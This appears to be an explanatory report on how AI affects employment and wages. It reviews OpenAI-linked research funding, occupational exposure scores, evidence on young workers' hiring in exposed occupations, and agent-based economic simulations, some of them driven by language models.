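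The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left American think tank, wants to attach benefits such as health coverage, retirement savings and training to a person instead of a job, so that people keep them when they change employers or work for themselves. As part of this system, it will design a prototype of "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when an occupation changes broadly. Ordinary unemployment insurance pays when an individual loses a job, so a freelance translator whose rates have fallen by a third usually gets nothing. Livelihood insurance might cover the loss if rates had fallen for translators in general.

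The system's designers would have to choose a measure of change, such as total employment or average pay in an occupation, and a threshold for payment. Average pay can mislead because it may rise when the lowest-paid translators leave the occupation, even if every remaining translator earns less. The designers would also have to decide whether to pay people when an occupation shrinks for reasons other than AI. The institute plans to identify the legal and technical changes that such a system would need.

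The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), also a think tank, will compare ways to spread ownership of capital, including employee shareholding, investment through pensions, and social wealth funds, which are similar to the public wealth funds in the Foundation's pledge. If AI moves income from wages to capital, people who own some of that capital will lose less. ECIPE will also develop a framework for a "Right to AI", meaning broader access to the technology.

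The other eight grants concern energy for data centers, AI in mathematical research, clinical software for Brazilian hospitals, self-improving AI, biological risks, AI safety training for national-security staff, oversight by South Korea's parliament, and a simulation by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore of how households respond to government policies.

Judging by OpenAI's summaries, none of the six projects on work and incomes would collect new data on employment or wages. They are closer to the Foundation's plans for new economic policies than to its plans for better measurement.

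### The Economic Research Exchange

The Exchange is closer to the measurement part of the pledge. It builds on earlier work by the company, which had in-house economists and outside collaborators before the Foundation announced anything on the subject. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) launched a research collaboration on the labor market and productivity, and said ChatGPT use offered a unique view of AI's economic effects. People were then sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. When it launched the Exchange on 8 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited economists to use some of its data to learn things traditional datasets could not show on their own.

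OpenAI's (2026) request for proposals listed ten research questions. The first is how to go beyond measuring exposure to AI and measure which occupations are losing work to it, gaining new tasks or growing. Another is how AI changes employers' behavior, including hiring, pay and job design. The rest range from household welfare and education to competition between firms, so a researcher in the Exchange may not be studying employment or wages.

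OpenAI also encouraged applicants who wanted to make causal claims to look for "credible identification", meaning a way to separate AI's effect from everything else happening at the time. Suppose that companies using ChatGPT heavily hire fewer junior staff. AI might be the reason, or companies in financial trouble might be both freezing hiring and using ChatGPT to save money. A researcher could get a clearer answer if some companies got access earlier than others for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans, such as OpenAI releasing a product in some countries first.

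Each project receives a single grant of $25,000 for its lead researcher or researchers and $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor. Short projects last two to six months, and others run for six to twelve. If OpenAI pays for an assistant throughout, a two-month project costs it $40,000 in cash and a twelve-month project costs $115,000. At those rates, 14 projects would cost roughly $560,000 to $1.6 million. OpenAI has not published a total and described the terms as preliminary.

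Many economists will value the data more than the money. Researchers who sign a nondisclosure agreement can use approved data on OpenAI's products and how people use them. OpenAI said it would not share conversations "under any circumstances", so a researcher might learn how much use of a product grew in a particular group of customers but could not read what those customers asked.

Usage data alone can't show what happens to pay, so a study of wages would also need payroll, tax or survey records. This may be why OpenAI gave priority to applicants who already had unusual data of their own. It also gave priority to those who had published in the field. OpenAI told applicants that its economists would not run analyses for them. The researcher or the assistant has to do that work, and OpenAI warned on the application form that whoever does it might have to pass a technical screening.

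Researchers decide how to design their studies and analyze the data. They must agree on milestones, which can include a "design lock" (when the research plan becomes fixed), and share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists. They must also coordinate publication with the company, which reviews the work for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last criterion leaves the most room for disagreement about independence. Each project must produce at least one written output, but a memo is enough, so the public may see fewer than 14 papers.

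Applicants had less than four weeks to submit proposals of up to three pages by the 5 July deadline. OpenAI planned to decide by 31 July and linked to the first cohort on 5 August. If work started then, the shortest projects could have finished in October 2026, while the longest would run until about August 2027. Getting data approved could delay these dates, because researchers must complete contracts and access procedures before they begin their analysis.

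OpenAI's published list of the cohort has 14 entries covering 19 people. Seven entries are for individual researchers at American universities: Daniel Björkegren (Columbia), Valentina González-Rostani (Southern California), Anders Humlum (Chicago), Balázs Kovács (Yale), Edward Miguel (Berkeley), Yechan Park (Harvard) and Germán Reyes (Middlebury). Three are for individuals elsewhere: Andres Algaba in Brussels, Antonin Bergeaud in Paris and Yasuhiro Tamba at Seinan Gakuin University in Japan. The other four are for teams: Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Zoe Cullen; Felix Tintelnot and Federico Huneeus; Paul Novosad and Sam Asher; and Kadeem Noray, Alexander Cline and Savannah Noray.

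The list names people and institutions but not research topics, so it doesn't show which projects are about employment or wages. Some members' other work suggests what they might study, but the Exchange should not get credit for research it didn't fund.

Humlum, for example, co-wrote *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, which links surveys of workers in Denmark to official labor market records. Most employers in occupations exposed to chatbots had started AI initiatives within two years of ChatGPT's release, and workers widely reported being more productive. Humlum and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between groups, and found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours. They could rule out effects larger than 2%. Data from OpenAI could help with a follow-up because people don't always remember accurately how much they used a chatbot.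 But the data would not cover people who used a competitor's product, and nothing in the published list indicates that Humlum's Exchange project is such a follow-up.

Reyes lists a $25,000 Exchange grant as principal investigator on a CV from August 2026, so OpenAI kept to the advertised amount in at least one case. The same CV lists two working papers on generative AI in higher education. One of the Exchange's ten questions is also about education, so the project could be about students instead of workers.

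The Russell Sage Foundation's *Employment Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a separate study of employment by Reyes and Joaquín Serrano. They will use records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, to see what more than 25,000 businesses pay for AI and how adoption affects local labor markets. The Russell Sage Foundation, which has no connection to the OpenAI Foundation, is providing $64,670. Because the study relies on spending records rather than ChatGPT usage, it will miss employees' use of free chatbots at work.

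OpenAI's list also includes three "economists in residence", who work part-time on the company's research team, and three graduate students as visiting researchers. These six are not members of the Exchange cohort, and the Foundation's $250 million does not fund their economic research.

### The fund with the GitLab Foundation

The company is also a partner in the AI for Economic Opportunity Fund, which the GitLab Foundation started in 2023. The other partners are the Annie E. Casey Foundation and Ballmer Group. In the latest round, the GitLab Foundation chose 16 organizations from more than 800 applications and gave them $250,000 each, or $4 million in total. OpenAI contributes engineers' time and API credits. The GitLab Foundation reported that OpenAI had previously also given $250,000 in direct funding for the second round.

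Most of the grants pay for AI services, such as career advice for job seekers and legal help for tenants facing eviction, rather than research. One of them, however, closely resembles the Foundation's research grants. It supports Project Iceberg, which MIT Media Lab's *Project Iceberg receives AI for Economic Opportunity grant from GitLab Foundation* describes as an effort to model and simulate population-scale systems, including labor markets. The project aims to identify, 12 to 18 months in advance, 18 million workers at risk of losing their jobs, so that they can retrain. Another grant went to the Development Innovation Lab for weather forecasts meant to reach 100 million farmers, the same number as in the OpenAI Foundation's farm program.

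The fund forecasts that the latest round will raise annual earnings by $1,735 per person for 27,478 people. OpenAI scheduled a public event for 3 September where grantees would demonstrate their projects (OpenAI, 2026).

### Company and Foundation money compared

The company's two research programs are worth roughly $1.6 million to $2.6 million in cash, at most about 1% of the Foundation's pledge. This estimate leaves out API credits, the value of the data and the cost of the company's own economists. Unlike the Foundation, the company has already named its recipients.

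| Payer | Program and sum | Recipients | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Economic pledge: initial $250 million | None named for research | Economic research, support for workers, new ways to share AI's gains | Committed in May 2026 |
| OpenAI (the company) | Policy grants: $1 million, plus up to $1 million in API credits | 14 projects | Developing and testing policy ideas | Awarded in August 2026; results due in 2027 |
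| OpenAI (the company) | Economic Research Exchange: $25,000 per project, plus $7,500 a month | 14 researchers or teams | Studies of AI's economic effects using OpenAI data | Cohort named in August 2026 |
| GitLab Foundation and partners, including OpenAI (the company) | AI for Economic Opportunity Fund, latest round: $4 million | 16 organizations | Mostly AI services to raise people's incomes | Awarded; demonstrations scheduled for September 2026 |

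## How well do current data show what AI does to jobs?

By autumn 2026, American data were good enough to show that AI had not caused mass job losses across the economy, but not whether AI was the reason young people were finding less work in occupations such as software development and customer support. Siddarth and Zaremba are therefore about half right when they justify the research strand by arguing that the systems people rely on to measure economic change "were built for a different era".

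Researchers at the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, were more optimistic about the data (EIG, 2025). They thought existing data were sufficient to tell whether AI was already destroying jobs on a large scale. They looked at several outcomes besides employment and used five measures of exposure to AI. But their claim is only about large losses in the present. The Foundation also wants to know what causes smaller changes and what will happen next, which requires much better data.

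### How researchers build an exposure score

Most studies of AI and jobs start by scoring each occupation's exposure. A widely used score comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, a team that included OpenAI researchers. The method has five steps:

1. Take the list of tasks for each occupation from O\*NET.
2. Rate each task. People and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without making the result worse.
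3. Turn the ratings into numbers. In the version that many later studies use, a task scores 1 if the model can do this alone, 0.5 if it needs extra software, and 0 otherwise.
4. Average the numbers for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that are more important or take longer.
5. Match the occupations to employment data and sort them into groups, often five, from least to most exposed.

Suppose a paralegal works 40 hours a week. The paralegal spends 20 hours drafting and summarizing, which a model can speed up on its own, and 10 hours searching case files, which a model can speed up only with extra software. The last 10 hours go to meeting clients and going to court. The paralegal's exposure is (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) ÷ 40, or 62.5%.

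In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI the company, Richmond (2026) counts a task in full even if the model needs extra software to do it. By that rule, the same paralegal's exposure is 75%.

Everyone in an occupation gets the same exposure score, even though a trainee lawyer and a senior partner, for example, do very different work. The scores also reflect what people expected of language models in 2023, and models have improved a lot since then.

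### Why exposure does not predict employment

A high exposure score means AI could save time on much of the work. It doesn't measure whether employers will use AI, whether the law or customers will still require a person, or how much more of the service people will buy if it gets cheaper. Richmond points out that court reporters are among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most jurisdictions a person must still certify each transcript.

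Lower prices can offset some of the job losses from AI. Suppose a translation firm's only cost is the labor of its 100 employees, and AI cuts the labor needed for each page by 20%. The firm would need only 80 people to produce the same number of pages. But if it passes the whole saving on to its customers, the price also falls by 20% and they order more, so the firm needs more than 80 people.

Economists describe how strongly demand responds to price with a number called the elasticity of demand, written here as e. If e is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. Employment equals labor per page times the number of pages. Labor per page is multiplied by 0.8, and the number of pages is multiplied by 0.8^(−e), so employment is multiplied by:

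(1 − 0.2)^(1 − e)

| Elasticity (e) | Pages sold | Labor per page | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 12% | Down 20% | Down 11% |
| 1 | Up 25% | Down 20% | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 40% | Down 20% | Up 12% |

The technology and the exposure score are the same in all three rows, but the firm's final headcount ranges from 89 to 112.

This formula assumes that labor is the firm's only cost, that customers get the whole saving, that wages stay constant, and that e is the same at every price. If labor is only half of the firm's costs, a 20% labor saving cuts the price by 10%. With e = 1.5, employment then falls by about 6% instead of rising by 12%, and it rises only if e exceeds 2.1. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, the price does not change and employment falls by the full 20%.

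### OpenAI's attempt to improve on exposure

Richmond's framework is meant to account for these differences. It covers 921 occupations and about 148 million American jobs, although the report also gives a total of 153.7 million. It combines exposure with two other judgments, about whether the work still needs a person and whether demand would grow enough to offset the labor saved. It then compares the results with how people use ChatGPT.

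| Group | Share of jobs | Exposed share of work time | Share with matching ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

The first group contains about 27 million jobs, but Richmond does not predict that they will disappear. The categories are meant to show where pressure on workers might appear first.

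The evidence on demand is the weakest. Richmond had no measured elasticities for most occupations, so the report relies on estimates from an OpenAI language model. Researchers gave the model a description of each occupation and asked how much more of the occupation's output people would want over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. The estimates for teachers range from 0.3 to 0.45 (ignoring the minus sign). The published figure for teachers in Wisconsin is 0.72, though Richmond considers the model's estimates largely consistent with published research. In the formula above, a 20% labor saving would cut teaching jobs by about 14% if e is 0.3 and by about 6% if e is 0.72.

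It can also be hard to tell which group an occupation belongs in. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which suggests employment growth. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a summary of the framework, uses them as an example of jobs that will reorganize, a group in which employment may fall.

ChatGPT use is highest in the group at greatest risk and almost as high in the group that could grow. Richmond treats the first finding as support for the framework. But the usage data show that people use AI more in exposed occupations, as an ordinary exposure score would predict. They provide little support for the framework's main addition, the distinction between exposed jobs that might shrink and those that might grow.

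Unemployment rose most in the group least exposed to AI, which is some evidence against large layoffs due to AI. But the method could miss a fall in hiring, because Richmond grouped unemployed people by their most recent occupation and so could not include graduates who have never had a job.

### What the main data sources show

| Source | What it shows | Usual delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
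| Household surveys | Who has a job, who wants one, and people's age, education and occupation | Weeks for the monthly survey, about a year for the larger annual one | Small groups of workers; employers' use of AI |
| Payroll records | Who works for each employer and what they earn | Up to a few months | Self-employed people; people nobody has hired; employers outside the sample |
| Job postings | Which jobs and skills employers advertise | Days | Whether anyone got the job; jobs that employers never advertise |
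| AI usage logs | What people ask one company's AI to do | Often months for outside researchers | Other companies' products; effects on employment and pay |

The official US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey. It works well for the whole workforce but not for narrow groups. If its sample included 40 customer service workers aged 22 to 25 one year and 34 the next, the 15% drop could easily be due to chance. The American Community Survey (ACS) is much larger, but its results take longer to come out. Researchers publishing in August 2026 were still using its results for 2024.

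The government's monthly survey of employers also produces results quickly, but it does not record workers' ages or occupations, and its first figures can be revised. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) reported that employers added 165,000 jobs in October and that the government had raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000. Healthy growth like this is hard to reconcile with mass displacement, but particular occupations could still be losing jobs.

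Records from payroll companies are more detailed. ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million Americans, lets researchers see anonymous monthly records with ages and job titles. But its clients are not typical. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that their ADP sample overrepresented large firms and people in occupations exposed to AI. About 30% of the job titles were missing, and the researchers filled these in where they could from the same worker's other records.

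Job postings are the fastest source but can change a lot from month to month. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reported a 29% gap in postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI in September, down from 40% in July. Employment in those occupations probably did not change nearly as fast. AI also makes job advertisements easier to write, which may encourage employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

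Usage logs record what people do with AI rather than what it could do in theory. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report for the AI company Anthropic, combined actual use and theoretical capability into a measure called "observed exposure". OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced usage figures for 165 types of work activity in nearly 100 countries.

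This use is hard to connect to jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* includes a random sample of messages from ChatGPT Business users who had given their department and role when they signed up. Of their work-related messages, 61.5% were generic, such as help with emails or scheduling. Another 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks that belong to a different one, which is more than two in five of the messages specific to any occupation.

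This is a problem for Richmond's usage figures. They do not include users' occupations, and they assign each message to the occupations that normally do the task. If a marketing manager asks ChatGPT to write code, the message counts as use in software development. The manager may no longer need a developer, or nobody might have written the code otherwise.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

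Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that something has changed for young workers. The three Stanford researchers followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month in the ADP records, from January 2021 to June 2026. They tracked the same firms throughout so that changes in ADP's client base would not affect the results.

The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

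Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both groups started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110, and the paper's main figure is the 19% gap between them. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in less exposed work, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

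Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young people already in those occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs than those in less exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged, though the records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which can be a large part of pay in exposed occupations.

The type of AI use also mattered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell where people mostly had AI do the tasks, while employment among workers over 40 grew slightly faster where people mostly worked with it. A general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI is involved.

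But education is a serious complication, because exposed occupations employ far more graduates. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation's workforce is more than 35% graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In an alternative sample it fell from 19 to 6, and a gap of 6 could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates' prospects, or that AI may be especially good at what people learn in college. In the second case, adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect.

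The pandemic also complicates the timing. Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI grew unusually fast in 2020, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed occupations, and then fell back. A return to normal would explain the decline until late 2022, when that lead had disappeared, but not why the exposed occupations then fell about 17 points behind.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the ACS, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in ADP and 21 in the ACS. They disagree mainly on education, health care and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs grew strongly in the ACS. Part of the difference arose because the Census Bureau changed its population estimates after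 revising its migration figures. With unadjusted counts of respondents, the ACS gap grows to almost 5 points.

Some results also depend on how the researchers set up the analysis. Earlier versions of the paper led with an estimate that adjusted for changes at each firm, but this estimate became more sensitive to those choices after improvements to the data. The new version leads with the simpler 19% comparison. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, the researchers acknowledge "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused and whether it holds outside their sample.

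Government records offer some support for the ADP results. A 2026 Census Bureau paper by Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in official employment data. Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), grouped new graduates by how exposed their college major was to AI. Among the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Grouping graduates by major helps check the ADP results because it can include those who never entered an exposed occupation.

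### Studies that find little change

The Budget Lab at Yale University has repeatedly looked for AI's effects across the economy. The lab's first study, in October 2025, used a dissimilarity index to measure how fast the mix of occupations was changing, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. The index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. If an economy of 100 workers goes from 30 clerks and 70 nurses to 25 clerks and 75 nurses, the index is 5%.

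The Yale researchers found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widely used. They also found no clear link between exposure and changes in employment or unemployment. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

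This is good evidence against a large, economy-wide shock, but it does not contradict the ADP results. If a firm stops hiring 23-year-old programmers and hires 40-year-old programmers instead, the mix of occupations stays the same. People aged 22 to 25 also make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and in 2022 about 57% of them worked in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. A 19% shortfall among these exposed workers amounts to roughly 1% of all employment in the sample, spread over more than three years, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily hide.

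Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested whether unemployment had risen among recent graduates, as it might if firms are hiring fewer young people for graduate jobs. They used the CPS to compare June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly by any of these comparisons, which is harder to reconcile with the ADP results. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed added almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

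A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed, so unemployment can stay flat while graduates' prospects get worse. The lower earnings in *Graduating into Disruption* fit this explanation, but its 5-point fall in employment does not. That fall is only among graduates in the most exposed majors, and averaging them with all other graduates would make it smaller and harder to detect in the CPS.

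Irwin and Brown (2026) also reported in the press in November, in *1m+ missing jobs*, that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. But slower hiring can have other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring had fallen since 2022 for all ages and at all levels of exposure to AI, as had the rate at which people left their jobs.

Researchers can also ask workers directly. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a representative poll of 1,250 employed adults that put AI job losses at about 3% of workers. Another 6% had moved into jobs that AI created, and 9% had received promotions connected to AI. But the poll included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Applicants who never got an interview also cannot know whether AI was the reason.

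### Pay and freelance work

Some researchers find an effect on pay instead of employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on how people use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations with heavy AI use than in others, and employment did not detectably change. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are using AI to hold down wages.

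This is almost the opposite of the Stanford result, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The largest effect, 24.3%, was among service workers, and top earners showed no significant effect, even though AI use is generally highest in well-paid office work. Low-paid workers also got unusually large raises during the staff shortages after the pandemic, so a slowdown once those shortages eased could look like an effect of AI.

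Freelance work could show changes earlier than ordinary employment, because a client can stop buying a service without laying anyone off. In November 2026 OpenAI published a separate study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, *Work at the Frontier: AI's effect on freelance work*. It found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, that clients were combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

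These findings show that AI is creating some work for freelancers, but not whether it creates more than it replaces. Clients with AI projects may be larger companies that always spent more. Higher budgets for AI projects also would not help a freelance illustrator whose clients now use AI to make their own pictures. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to track the same freelancers' earnings over time, both on and off the platform. Even then, the results might not apply to employees, whose employers have more reasons to keep them when their tasks change.

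### Which data would settle the disagreement

Most of these studies are compatible because they measure different things. Total employment can grow while firms hire fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Researchers disagree mainly about how widespread the hiring gap is and how much of it AI caused.

To find out how widespread the fall in young workers' employment is, researchers need frequent records on everyone in work, with ages and occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this the ideal data set. It would show whether young people missing from the payrolls of ADP's clients had found similar jobs at firms outside the sample, such as startups. American states already collect quarterly earnings records from nearly all employers to run unemployment insurance, but most do not ask for workers' occupations. Adding occupations would bring these records much closer to the ideal, and the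 Foundation's "BLS-like" systems could include this sort of improvement.

Showing that AI caused a change in jobs is harder. Researchers would need to know which firms use AI, when they started and what for, and link this to the firms' payrolls. They cannot do this with the ADP records because the firms are anonymous. Danish data come closer, and the study there by Humlum and colleagues found no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Even linked records would not prove that AI caused a change, because firms that adopt AI early may already differ from the rest.

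Such records would also help test the main rival explanations, including remote work. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was related to remote work. In the ADP data, however, the gap remains after adjusting for remote work, and it also appears in jobs that people can't do from home. Bank tellers and receptionists are useful test cases because they are exposed to AI but usually work on site.

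Even with better employment records, researchers would not know the elasticity of demand. To estimate it for translation, for example, they would need to know what customers paid and how many pages they bought before and after translators began using AI. Statistical agencies do not routinely collect these data for each occupation, so Richmond had to ask a language model for estimates.

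## How would an AI simulation of an economy predict jobs and wages?

In an economic simulation, imaginary workers and firms hire, work and shop month after month, and the program records how many people have jobs and what they earn. AI can make decisions for the simulated people, and it can also be the technology that changes their work. Siddarth and Zaremba want both, because they ask for simulations that use AI to show how economies might evolve "as capabilities improve". Most of the systems researchers had published by autumn 2026 do only one.

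### An ordinary agent-based model

In an ordinary agent-based model, the simulated households and firms follow fixed rules. Lengnick (2013), in *Agent-based macroeconomics*, built a deliberately small model with 1,000 households and 100 firms. Each household has money, shops at seven firms and works for at most one. Each firm has workers, a stock of goods, a price and a wage. Households know only the prices at those seven firms and the wage their employer pays.

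A month has 21 working days and goes roughly like this:

1. A firm that could not fill a vacancy last month raises its wage by a random amount of up to 1.9%. A firm that has had no trouble filling its jobs for 24 months lowers its wage.
2. Each firm compares its unsold goods with last month's sales. If it has less than a quarter of a month's sales in stock, it opens a job. If it has more than a full month's sales, it chooses a worker at random to dismiss a month later.
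3. Firms that are short of goods may raise their prices by up to 2%, and firms with too many may cut them. Prices stay close to a range of 2.5% to 15% above the cost of production.
4. Unemployed people visit up to five firms and take a job if it pays enough. People with jobs look around less often, unless their pay has fallen below the minimum they want.
5. Firms produce goods every day and households buy them. Richer households spend more, but a smaller share of their money.
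6. At the end of the month, firms pay wages, keep a small reserve and distribute the rest as profit. Anyone who spent the month unemployed lowers their minimum acceptable pay by 10%.

None of these rules includes the unemployment rate. To get it, Lengnick counted the households without an employer. The average wage is likewise the average of what the firms pay. Over a 50-year stretch of the simulation, unemployment moved between 0% and 4.3%, and booms and slumps appeared without any outside shock.

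Lengnick kept technology fixed, but a researcher could study automation by letting each worker produce 20% more. Unsold goods would pile up, so firms would dismiss workers and cut prices. Employment would then depend on how much more people bought at the lower prices, as in the translation firm example.

### Fitting the model to a real labor market

To say anything about a particular country, researchers have to calibrate the model, which means choosing its numbers so that it behaves like that country's economy. Lengnick aimed only to reproduce general patterns, such as business cycles.

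del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), in *Automation and occupational mobility*, went further for the United States. They divided the labor market into 464 occupations and used records from 2010 to 2017 to work out how often people moved from each occupation to every other. They then put the model through an artificial boom and slump, and adjusted the rates at which jobs ended and opened until unemployment and vacancies moved together as they had in the United States after 2007.

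After calibrating the model, they phased in automation over 30 years, using earlier estimates of which occupations computers could take over. Unemployment rose from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7% and then fell back. When they let workers move into any occupation equally easily, it rose only from 4.1% to 4.7%. Much of the increase therefore came from workers being unable to move into the new jobs. For example, dispatchers and pharmacy aides had the same estimated risk of automation, but long-term unemployment rose by 19% among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides, who could move into other work more easily.

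These figures depend on the main scenario's generous assumption that every job automation removes reappears in another occupation. The model therefore measures the harm from workers having to change occupations, not from there being fewer jobs. It also leaves out wages.

Larger models have many more numbers to set. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) adds bank lending and a housing market, so a housing slump can spread to the rest of the economy. It favors a statistical method called approximate Bayesian inference, in which researchers run the model with many candidate settings to find which ones produce results that resemble the real data.

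### What changes when a language model decides

The rules for behavior are often the least certain parts of these models. In Lengnick's model, all unemployed workers lower the wage they demand by 10% a month, regardless of age. A language model could generate different responses for different people without anyone writing a rule for each.

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) was among the first attempts to do this for a whole economy. It replaced the rules for 100 households with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Each household starts with a name, an age and a job, and the ages and wages follow the 2018 US distributions.

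Every month, the program writes a prompt that describes the household's situation. In one example, Adam Mills is a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York who will earn $84,144.58 if he works this month, less than last month because wages are falling. The prompt also lists his recent spending, his taxes, the price of essential goods, his savings of $12,456.42 and the interest rate. It ends with questions about how willing he is to work and how much he plans to spend.

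The language model returns two numbers between 0 and 1. If it returns 0.8 for work and 0.3 for spending, Adam has an 80% chance of working that month and plans to spend 30% of his savings and income. Ordinary code does everything else, including calculating the unemployment rate. It adds up what people produce and want to buy, then raises wages and prices if goods are scarce or lowers them if there are too many.

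Each household also has a memory. The program includes the previous month's exchange in the next prompt. Every three months, the language model also writes a short reflection on the economy, and these reflections can influence later decisions. Without them, inflation came close to 15% in the first three years.

One run simulating 100 households over 20 years took two hours and cost about $30, or about an eighth of a cent for each of 24,000 monthly decisions. At the same price per person, simulating all 151 million American workers would cost about $45 million. Models of that quality have become much cheaper since 2023, but researchers need to repeat each run many times because language models do not always give the same answer and researchers must test every assumption. Lengnick's model can run on an ordinary desktop computer.

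The main attraction of simulating households with a language model is flexibility. When Li and colleagues added one sentence to the prompts saying that the government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19, simulated unemployment jumped. With fixed rules, they would have had to decide in advance how a pandemic affects each household. But GPT-3.5's training data probably included accounts of what happened in 2020, and it could not have included accounts of an economy that AI has already transformed.

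### How equilibrium models differ

Economists more often use equilibrium models. These describe households and firms with equations, assume that each does the best it can at current prices, and solve for the wages and prices that make all their plans compatible. A common version, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, adds random shocks to explain booms and recessions.

Lengnick's main objection is that such models assume the economy coordinates itself and so rule out some crises from the start. In an agent-based model, supply and demand may come into balance, but they don't have to. Lengnick concedes that this freedom has drawbacks. The modeler can choose almost any rules, and in a complicated model it can be hard to tell which rule caused which result. An equilibrium model with a few equations is usually easier to check.

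Equilibrium models and other compact theories can also describe economies with very capable AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares several long-run cases. If AI remains a tool that needs human input, AI's share of income rises for a while and then shrinks, and inequality returns toward its earlier level. If AI becomes transformative, income from human work becomes negligible compared with income from capital. A few equations are enough to show these long-run results, but simulated individuals are more useful for studying the transition, when some people lose work and others don't, and policymakers have to decide whom to help and for how long.

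### Twenty displaced workers

A forecast for those years depends heavily on behavior. For example, if AI displaces 20 workers at an insurance office and a constant share p of those still jobless finds work each month, the number still jobless after six months is 20 × (1 − p)^6.

| Months after displacement | Jobless if 10% find work each month | Jobless if 30% find work each month |
|---|---|---|
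| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

After six months, about 11 people are still jobless in one case and about 2 in the other. AI has the same abilities and displaces the same people in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the assumed chance of finding work.

That chance depends partly on what the workers do, which AI agents are meant to simulate. A language model might have a 58-year-old with savings hold out for a similar job and a 26-year-old with rent to pay take the first offer. It might have others retrain, move to another city or stop looking.

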